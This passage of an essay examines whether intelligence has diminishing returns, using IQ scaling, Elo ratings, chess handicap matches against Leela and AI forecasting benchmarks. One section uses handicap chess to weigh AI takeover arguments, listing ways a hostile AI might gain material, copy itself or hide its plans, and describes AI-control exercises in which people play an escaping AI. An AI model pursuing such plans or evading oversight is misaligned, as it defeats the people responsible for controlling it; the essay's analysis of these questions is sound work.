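These are extreme cases, and some of the scales look odd. Those for the second survey resemble staircases, with long stretches of nearly equal scores separated by large jumps. Bond and Lang reply that such a scale may suit children who differ mainly in whether they can recognise letters, recognise words or understand a text. In the first survey, the scale with the least growth gave kindergarten scores that looked closer to a normal curve than the original scores. Anyone who prefers bell curves, as makers of IQ tests do, would have little reason to reject that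 scale for its shape.

They also tried a less arbitrary rule, choosing the scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. On these scales, the gap grew by 0.26 in the first survey, all of it after first grade, and shrank by about 0.05 in the second. As a further check on the first survey, they held every child's rank fixed and changed only the spacing between ranks from one grade to the next, as the original scale does. The gap grew by 0.09 or 0.13, depending on which grade's ranking they used.

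More sophisticated scoring doesn't remove the problem. Perrier's example of an interval scale comes from the simplest version of item response theory, in which each extra unit of ability raises the log odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by one. Some researchers take this to show that the units are equal. But Bond and Lang point out that if we stretch the ability scale and adjust the formula to match, the new version fits the answers exactly as well, so we can't use the data to choose between the two. Setting the mean to 100 and the standard deviation to 15 doesn't help either, because it fixes only the centre and spread of the scores.

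The remaining option is to take the spacing between scores from something outside the test. In *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2018) set each score's value to the average years of education that children with that score eventually completed. On this scale, and after correcting for errors in the tests, they found no racial component in how the Black–white gap developed over the first eight years of school. This scale has a countable unit, the year of education, but it makes returns in education constant by definition. A test for diminishing returns therefore needs some other outcome.

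## Chess ratings, winning odds and piece handicaps

Unlike IQ tests, chess ratings are based on contests with clear results, which show how far apart two players are as well as which is better. A chess rating measures skill at one game, not general intelligence. But if any existing scale of mental skill could show whether returns diminish, chess ratings would be a good candidate because they are built on millions of results.

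### From winning odds to Elo ratings

A chess player gets one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for contests between pairs, gives every player a positive number called a strength. The odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 3 should score three points for every one scored by an opponent of strength 1, an average of 0.75 per game. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, A's expected score per game is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

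The model predicts that odds multiply, which can be tested against real games. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, then A's odds against C should be 6 to 1, even if A and C have never played each other.

Elo ratings, which the international chess federation FIDE uses, are a logarithm of strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the conversion as 400 times the base-10 logarithm. Ten times the strength is therefore worth 400 points, and a player who leads by *d* points is 10<sup>*d*/400</sup> times as strong as the opponent. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) by *a* gives the usual formula for the leader's expected score:

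*E* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The constants help the numbers match an earlier chess ranking system, according to Ord, and have no deeper meaning.

Adding 100 points to every rating leaves all these predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying every strength by seven. In Stevens's terms, Elo is an interval scale and strength is a ratio scale. Unlike IQ, chess also has a way to identify equal steps in skill. Two gaps are equal if the better player scores the same share of the points in both. But equal gaps are equal differences on the Elo scale and equal ratios on the strength scale. Game results cannot show which scale is better, because both always predict the same results.

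Suppose a player improves in steps of 400 Elo points and keeps meeting the same opponent.

| Elo lead over the opponent | Strength, with the opponent at 1 | Expected score | Gain in score from the last step | Gain per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −800 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | – |
| −400 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.045 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.0009 |

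The improvement is linear in Elo and exponential in strength, while the score follows an S-curve that flattens just below one. If we treat Elo points as equal steps, returns in points scored increase until the player catches up with the opponent and then diminish, but if we treat units of strength as equal steps, returns diminish from the start. Ord criticizes papers that say chess programs improve only linearly, unlike AI in other fields, because the difference may come from Elo's logarithmic scale.

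### Computing power and playing strength

Most of the evidence on how playing strength changes with an input concerns computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. IBM's engineers had expected about 200 when they planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. For programs that play Go, the same increase in computing power was associated with 246 more points.

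Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvements require exponentially more computing power. They contrast this with the power law that economists usually assume, in which output is proportional to the input raised to a fixed exponent. But chess programs also follow a power law when performance is measured by strength instead of Elo. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies strength by 10<sup>242/400</sup>, or about four, so the exponent is about 0.6. Returns to computing power still diminish, since the exponent is below one, but far less severely than on the Elo scale.

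Thompson and colleagues also fit a power law to Elo ratings and get an exponent of 0.05. They compare this with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output, and infer that an extra unit of ordinary capital brings far more than an extra unit of computing. The chess figure can't support this comparison, because an exponent is an elasticity, which requires a ratio scale, and the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 10,000 points to every rating would not change the prediction for any game, but it would lower the exponent to about 0.01. The exponent for strength, 0.6, does not depend on the zero, and it is larger than the figures for capital. I wouldn't read much into that either, since strength at chess isn't output in the economist's sense.

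Their result for weather forecasts is easier to interpret because temperature has units. The average error of three-day forecasts fell by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing power.

The chess figure may also overstate the effect of hardware, because programming methods improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

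A cleaner test holds the method fixed and changes only the compute. Jones (2021) did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with a chain of tokens. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose by 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Neumann and Gros ran similar tests on Connect Four and Pentago, another game about lining up tokens, and found that strength rises as compute to the power of 0.55 in both. They don't know why Hex differs, but suggest that the type of game or the design of the networks may be the reason.

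| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Strength multiplied by | Exponent for strength | Compute advantage needed for odds of 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.1 times |
| Go | 246 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 3.5 times |
| Hex | 500 | 18 | 1.25 | 1.7 times |

Returns to compute diminish in every game when measured in Elo. They also diminish when measured in strength, except in Hex, where they increase because ten times the compute makes a program eighteen times as strong. The last column is the same on either scale because it relates an amount of compute to a share of the points, which anyone could check by playing the games.

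Jones rounds the Hex figure to a rule of thumb that a program with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a much simpler game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. This game fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with strength equal to the number of draws.

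If Hex worked like that, strength would measure something real, such as the number of strategies a program has had the chance to consider. That would be a reason, independent of the match results, to prefer strength to Elo. Jones says that, on his evidence, the resemblance can only be treated as a coincidence. The other games in the table don't show it, since their exponents are well below one.

### Limits of the rating scale

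An Elo rating describes a player's results against a particular pool of opponents. In early 2026, a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, played more than 400 fast games against strong humans. Its performance was worth about 2614 on FIDE's scale for slow chess, 2582 on FIDE's scale for blitz (fast chess), 2860 on the website Lichess's blitz scale and 3036 on Chess.com's, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

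Rating pools can differ in their zero points, which would be harmless, but they can also differ in the gaps between players. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, one of the opponents, was rated over 2850 on Lichess and over 3200 on Chess.com. By those figures, he and the program were roughly level on one site, and he was more than 160 points ahead on the other.

Another weakness is the assumption that odds multiply. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. Each wins one pairing and loses the other, so all three get the same rating. The formula therefore predicts an even contest between any two of them, but the result of every game is certain. Jones mentions rock-paper-scissors as a game in which Elo ratings are entirely uninformative. Chess fits the assumption much better, but a program's results can still depend on the particular opponent,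 as handicap games show.

The winning odds for very large rating gaps are also extrapolated, because nobody plays the million or so games needed to check them. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal, who had a rating of about 1100, describes playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The rating gap implied a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning. titotal thought the real chance was probably much lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

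Draws make rating gaps harder to interpret at the top of the scale. Nobody has solved chess, but the vast majority of games between engines end in draws, as do most games between correspondence players who may consult engines. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) takes this as a sign that perfect play leads to a draw. If an engine wins two games out of a hundred against a rival and draws the other 98, it scores 51%, a lead of only 7 Elo points, although the rival never wins. Two players who never draw and split their games 51 to 49 are also 7 points apart. Organisers of engine tournaments get more decisive games by starting from unbalanced positions, so the measured gap between two engines also depends on the starting positions.

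Finite games such as chess also have a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. In simpler games, programs already reach it. Neumann and Gros found that Connect Four ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of network size until the programs were within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, then levelled off. Perfect players also exist for Hex on boards up to 9 × 9, and Jones set the perfect player's rating to zero and gave all other players negative ratings.

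Jones's results show that the ceiling on skill depends on the game. Each extra row and column on a Hex board added about 500 Elo points to the distance between random and perfect play, so a 9 × 9 board has room for about 3,000 points more skill than a 3 × 3 board. The same AlphaZero method would seem to stop yielding returns early on a small board and much later on a large one. If politics or business resembles a very large board, flat returns in small games are poor evidence about it. Jones could measure how far his programs were from perfect play only because he had a perfect opponent to compare them with, and no such opponent exists for chess.

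Perfect play doesn't guarantee the highest score against imperfect opponents. A player who never makes a losing move will not lose from an even position, but may pass up many chances to set traps. In a losing position, every move loses against perfect replies, so a program that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between moves. A program that models human mistakes can do much better.

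### Handicap games

Jones also measured how far compute used in training can replace compute used to search for moves during play. For each tenfold increase in training compute, he could cut search compute by a factor of about fifteen and keep the rating the same. This finding doesn't depend on how the ratings are spaced, because it compares programs of equal skill. Handicaps in chess allow the same kind of comparison between skill and pieces.

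In a handicap game, or a game at odds, the stronger player starts without some pieces. titotal played handicap games against Stockfish and won 2% of the time when Stockfish was missing a rook, about half the time when it was missing both bishops, and 90% of the time when it was missing its queen.

The Leela project has since built versions of its program for handicap games. The table combines match results from a Vietnamese news report, VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, from the grandmaster Larry Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and from the project's own posts. One of those posts, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), describes the largest test in slow chess.

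| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Human's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara (2024, before the special versions) | rapid and blitz | Navara won 7–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | rapid and blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Benjamin won 4.5–3.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
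| Rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| Queen for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | bullet (very fast) | drawn match |

The opponents named in the table are all grandmasters. Benjamin is a former United States champion who was 60 at the time of his match, and Nakamura is one of the world's best players of fast chess. Xiong won a $300 prize as the first player to beat the program over a series of games, after several other grandmasters had failed. On his first day, he lost more games than he won.

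Players with an extra rook had to play almost perfectly to win. In Jerusalem, nobody won such a game with a Lichess accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with accuracies above 90%.

The Leela Chess Zero project uses results like these to estimate the rating a human would need to play its engine evenly at each handicap. In slow chess, the estimate is a FIDE rating of about 2600 when the engine starts without a knight, about 2400 without a rook and perhaps 2000 without both knights. A player rated 2400 is typically an international master, one rank below grandmaster.

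The handicap that makes two named players equal is an exchange rate between skill and resources. For example, a rook makes up for the difference in skill between an international master and Leela. Establishing this requires two players, a missing piece, a time limit and a score close to 50%, but no unit of intelligence or chess skill. Replacing every Elo rating with its square root, or with the strength it stands for, would not change the handicap that makes the match even.

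Economists study preferences in the same way. They can find out how many pears a shopper would accept for an apple without measuring the shopper's satisfaction. An even score in a handicap match corresponds to the shopper being indifferent between the apple and the pears.

We again need units to measure how the exchange rate changes from one handicap to the next. Beginners learn that a knight is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. By that count, going from a missing knight to a missing rook increases Leela's handicap by 2 pawns and lowers the break-even rating by 200 points, or 100 points per pawn. Going from a missing rook to two missing knights adds 1 more pawn and lowers the rating by another 400 points. Each further pawn would then seem to matter much more than the one before.

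But the Leela project considers the traditional values suitable only for endgames. For the start of a game, it values a knight at about 3 pawns and a rook at about 4. If two knights count as 6, the steps from a knight to a rook and from a rook to two knights both come to 200 rating points per pawn, so the relationship is a straight line. But the project revised its values partly in response to these same results, so the line is straight at least partly by construction, just as an earlier choice of intelligence scores made returns constant by definition.

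Thinking time is also a resource, and it changes the rate a great deal. Leela played the Jerusalem games at blitz speed, while the humans had 90 minutes, enough time to notice its traps. Its results at rook odds there corresponded to a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz games against grandmasters in the world top 50.

Even with the piece and the time limit fixed, a rating doesn't fully describe a player. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2321 against the whole field and 2417 against titled players, although under the Elo model it should be the same against everyone. Seventeen games against titled players are too few to rule out chance, but the project says this pattern is normal for its handicap programs. Their settings allow early draws by repetition when the human has started well, and weaker players accept those draws while stronger ones play on.

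The choice of program matters even more. According to VnExpress, Leela is about as strong as Stockfish at normal chess. Yet titotal, with a rating of 1100, usually beat Stockfish when it played without its queen, while according to the Leela project, a human must now be almost as strong as an international master to break even against its queen-odds program in blitz. The time limits may have differed, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain all of it.

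Stockfish looks for the best move against the best reply. The Leela versions were trained against networks that imitate human players, and they choose moves that people find hard to answer. An article on Lichess describes Leela retreating to avoid a trade of pieces, a move that an opponent of its own strength would probably punish. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in handicap chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best moves, and may even require sacrificing more material. So two programs can have about the same rating in normal games but very different exchange rates against the same human. The exchange rate applies to a particular pair of players under particular conditions and can't be deduced from their ratings.

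Some of the public statistics probably overstate Leela's strength. The post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* analyses many games by ordinary Lichess users, and its author suspects that people who start winning consistently move on to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing stay at the same one. Humans may also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. The organised matches largely avoid the first problem because the opponents and the handicap were agreed beforehand.

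### From chess to takeover

titotal's experiment was a contribution to the argument over AI takeover. Some people hold that an AI system's initial lack of resources would hardly matter, because a sufficiently intelligent system would find a plan that overcomes any imbalance. titotal objected that the same reasoning would make it obvious that Stockfish could reliably beat an amateur without its queen, which it could not. Enough material made up for an enormous difference in skill.

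Critics on the forums where the post appeared replied that Stockfish was the wrong opponent, since nobody had trained it to play from hopeless positions against weak players. The Leela programs' results support them. An amateur with an extra queen can no longer expect to beat the best of these programs. But this doesn't show that intelligence can overcome any imbalance. Leela still loses if the handicap is large enough, and titotal is still right that anyone could beat a program left with only a king and 3 pawns. Better training and search moved the break-even point in a few years, while the pieces and the rules stayed the same.

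*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* concludes that a few games against Leela add some nuance to many people's strong intuition that structural advantages usually beat intelligence in a conflict. It also reports that one friend said a conversation about Leela had made the risk from AI easier to understand. I think the games can't support a much stronger conclusion. They show that a large material advantage doesn't guarantee a win against a much more skilled opponent, even in a game as simple as chess, but not how large an advantage would be enough anywhere else.

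Some critics went further and said that we can learn basically nothing about a real confrontation between people and a powerful AI from the handicap at which an amateur beats Stockfish. The objection applies just as well to anyone who cites Leela as evidence that AI would win. An exchange rate holds under fixed conditions, and the conditions of chess are unusually fixed. Both sides see the whole board and take turns to move. Pieces can't change sides, and players can gain new ones only by promoting pawns. An AI system could add to its own material by making money, copying itself or persuading people to help it. It could also hide its plans, which Leela can't do.

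Other differences favour the humans. In a comment on titotal's post, one reader noted that in chess, a losing player can't flip over the board. People who became suspicious of an AI system could cut off its electricity, change its access to computers or call on other AI systems. titotal's post itself pointed out that intelligence would be of little help to an AI system against a missile heading for the building that houses its servers. How much these options help depends on whether people notice the danger before the AI system has made itself hard to stop. Chess offers no evidence on this, because both players know from the first move that they are in a contest.

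Practice also matters. Xiong, who won the queen-for-knight challenge, said he had benefited from many earlier games against Leela's queen-odds programs. titotal also adapted to having extra material by trading pieces whenever possible, whereas Stockfish played as it always did. A government facing its first serious takeover attempt would have no such practice. The AI system might have none either, although it could have learned a great deal about how people behave, as Leela learned about human play from networks that imitate people.

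Handicap games could be designed to resemble the real problem more closely. Researchers on AI control, who look for ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems are trying to escape or cause harm, propose having a team of people play the hostile AI and attack the safeguards. In the version that *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes, the attackers get more thinking time than the AI would have, AI assistance and the chance to retry after failing. If they still can't get through, a system of similar ability with fewer advantages presumably couldn't either. The result would apply only to one attacker and one set of defences, just as a result at rook odds against an international master applies only to that matchup. The post expresses doubt that it would hold for long, because developers would keep making the system cleverer and giving it more tools.

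## Forecasting accuracy and the limits of prediction

Chance limits forecasting in a way it doesn't limit chess, where perfect play exists even though nobody has computed it. Even the best possible forecaster can't reliably call a fair coin. If elections and wars also depend partly on chance, any forecaster will sometimes be wrong about them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already about as good at predicting these events as anyone can be. Of the claims that human ability is already near its limit, this is probably the easiest to test, because forecasters state probabilities that anyone can later compare with what happened.

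In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which human limitations matter so much that AI can "blow past human performance", as it did in chess. They think many other tasks have a high irreducible error, which nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and they are most confident of this when the humans work in teams, especially with simple automated tools. They acknowledge that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

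If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, no AI system can forecast much better than they do. A clear AI lead would therefore refute the claim that people are near the limit. A tie would only weakly support it, because AI systems might fail to outperform people for some other reason, such as relying on the same news reports. Testing this claim, like other claims about particular agents, doesn't require a scale for intelligence.

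### What a Brier score measures

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score on that question is (*o* − *p*)². The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that this is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters have an incentive to report the probability they believe.

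Murphy split the score into three parts in 1973, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share *r* of the events happened, uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*), which is the score a forecaster would get by forecasting *r* for every question. To get the other two parts, we group the questions by the forecast they received. Calibration error is the average squared difference between a group's forecast and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared difference between that share and the overall share *r*, so it is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

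Suppose 30 of 100 events happen, 5 of them in one half of the questions and 25 in the other.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 10% on one half, 50% on the other | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The forecaster in the bottom row sorts the questions as well as the forecaster in the row above but is too confident. A simple program could learn from past results to change 0% to 10% and 60% to 50%. So if an AI system beat people only by being better calibrated, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that people with simple tools would match it. That argument wouldn't apply to an AI system with much higher resolution, because it would distinguish events that look alike to people.

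### Why nobody knows the irreducible error

Despite its name, the uncertainty term is not the irreducible error. It is the score of someone who knows only how often such events happen, and good forecasters beat it. Let *q* be the probability of an event given everything that anyone could find out in time. The expected score on that question is then

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is zero when the forecast equals *q*. But nobody observes *q*, because each event has only one outcome, either happening or not.

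A forecaster's score doesn't show whether a better forecast was possible. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 20% chance and 20 of them happen, for a Brier score of 0.16, where zero is perfect. Each event may really have had a one in five chance, in which case nobody could have expected to do better. Or the governments involved may have already made their decisions, and clues in public documents would have revealed which 20 events were coming. A better forecaster could then have scored close to zero. Finding a hundred other forecasters with the same score wouldn't show which explanation is right, since they might all have missed the same clues.

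Easy questions can also make forecasters of different skill look about equally good. Suppose 90 questions out of 100 are so obvious that everyone gets a perfect score of zero on them. A forecaster who averages 0.2 on the other ten then scores 0.02 overall, and one who averages 0.1 scores 0.01. The second forecaster's average error on the harder questions is half the first's, but their overall scores differ by only 0.01.

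Disagreement between forecasters provides some evidence about the limit of prediction. If two people give probabilities *a* and *b*, the squared error of their average forecast is lower than the average of their squared errors by exactly (*a* − *b*)²/4, whatever happens. Suppose two equally accurate forecasters typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts improves on both by 0.01, so neither was at the limit. Two forecasters who agree may be at the limit or may share a mistake.

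There are good reasons to believe that prediction has some limit. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that any system in a given state can develop in several ways, and that observation errors make prediction harder still. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements keep growing, so each halving of those errors adds roughly the same number of days to the range of a useful forecast. More precise measurement therefore has diminishing returns, and measurement error and forecast range both have units. But these are returns to better instruments rather than to intelligence, and nobody has made a comparable calculation for elections or wars.

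### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet. It generates some questions from data such as share prices and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It compares the systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists early results in which superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121 (lower is better). The best AI models scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecast.

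By October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower scores are better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

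The superforecasters' ForecastBench score fell from 0.096 to 0.081 although the institute had collected no new forecasts from them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty so that forecasters who answered different questions can appear on one leaderboard. The scores can therefore rank forecasters, but they don't measure how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

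In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best of these systems, made by Cassi AI, trailed the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, by the AI company Lightning Rod, reports that the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall, but that Cassi's system was the first AI system to beat it on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

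That change was quick. In April, the best AI system had a Brier score of 0.059 on those questions and the superforecasters had about 0.039, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. Good Judgment described the AI's error as about 50% larger. The leaderboard uses an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and Epoch AI puts an uninformed guess at 50. On that index, the superforecasters scored 80.3 and the AI scored 75.8, which makes the gap sound much smaller. The index appears to be 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so both descriptions are correct.

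Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Experiments in an earlier research project found that teams consistently outperform individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. The objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, so matching the median of two-year-old solo forecasts doesn't refute it.

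Another problem is that AI systems can copy the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench can show a system the current market price, which already combines the opinions of many people. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of those with enough resolved questions did worse than the price they received, and that none reliably beat it. Because a system can get the crowd's score by repeating the price, without any skill of its own, the fact that many systems score just below the crowd doesn't show that the crowd is near the limit of prediction.

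Betting profits would be better evidence that market prices don't already reflect everything knowable, since nobody could expect to profit from prices that did. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A gambler with no skill betting at fair prices would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this. That would be strong evidence of skill if someone had picked the trader in advance, but it is much weaker for a trader who became known for winning, because prediction markets have millions of users.

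### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that comes closer to the original claim. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots, chosen by their results on other questions. In spring 2026, both teams were scored on the same 99 questions, on subjects including geopolitics, economics and sport. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots couldn't see, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

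The bots' score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of zero is a tie. The last column below converts the average score back into the ratio b/p.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Bots' probability as a share of Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89.3% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91.5% |
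| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 83.8% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 81.8% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither of the last two gaps is statistically significant, and neither is the improvement between them. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are hard to reconcile with a bot team more than about 2.4% ahead on this measure. In the individual rankings, human pros still took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

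A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far below the best ten. Copying AI systems makes it cheaper to forecast many questions, but adding weaker forecasters to a team can make each forecast less accurate.

By the end of 2026, AI had matched a team of trained humans on short-range questions but had not clearly beaten it. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But the results up to this point would look the same whether AI's accuracy was about to level off at human level or keep rising past it. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027, and only results from after it passes them can show which is happening.

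On 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, the first AI win in this open contest. Hundreds of entrants had forecast matters such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covers only about four months. Entrants also earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, which favours programs that can update their forecasts continually. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, yet it beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. More effort and money evidently did not reliably produce better forecasts in this contest, although luck could have strongly affected the results of a single season.

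In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen compares such wins to exhibition results but thinks AI systems are not close to their ceiling. Some can't read web pages that people can, and some are overconfident or misapply probability. If systems that make these mistakes can match the best people, fixing the mistakes should make them better still. The exception would be if people have weaknesses that the systems already avoid and the two sets of weaknesses happen to balance at the limit, which would be quite a coincidence.

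Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, in 2026. Random errors shouldn't keep falling on the same side. Some experts reply that advances in AI are so closely linked that the misses amount to one large mistake rather than many. The post treats forecasting many years ahead and predicting what would happen if a policy were adopted as open problems for AI.

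### What "meaningfully outperform" would have to mean

A large enough tournament could detect a tiny AI lead, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that it wasn't meaningful. If nobody sets a threshold beforehand, they can say the same of any lead. Halving the remaining avoidable error would be a natural threshold, but nobody knows how much of the error is avoidable.

One could instead use the gap between superforecasters and the general public, which forecasters already regard as important. That gap was 0.025 in the early ForecastBench results. If AI kept improving by 0.016 a year after reaching parity, its lead would be that large in about a year and a half. If AI scores stayed near the human level for several years while AI improved at other tasks, the claim would look much stronger.

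Lead time has the advantage of being measured in days. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. An AI system that was as reliable at 300 days as the best human team at 60 would be the better forecaster by any reasonable standard. This comparison expresses a difference in skill as a difference in time, much as handicap chess expresses it in pieces, and it doesn't depend on whether equal differences in Brier score represent equal differences in skill.

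A fair contest would also need new geopolitical questions and a team of trained people who could talk to one another. The organisers would have to decide what tools the team could use. Skilled forecasters already do research with AI, and a team that relied on the same AI system as its opponent would probably score close to it however good the system became. Narayanan and Kapoor specified "simple automated tools", which seems to exclude using such a system.

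Even if AI forecasts were never more than equal to human ones in accuracy, they would still be cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A government or an AI system could use AI forecasts for thousands of small decisions that no human team would have time to consider.

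### From 90% to 99.9%

Some people argue that accuracy itself has sharply diminishing returns, even when no irreducible error limits it. The table adds a system that is right 99.99% of the time to the earlier example of systems that are right 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. The last column gives each system's chance of getting 100 decisions in a row right if its mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Log odds | Gain in log odds | Chance of 100 correct in a row |
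|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 2.2 | – | 0.00003 |
| 99% | 9 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.37 |
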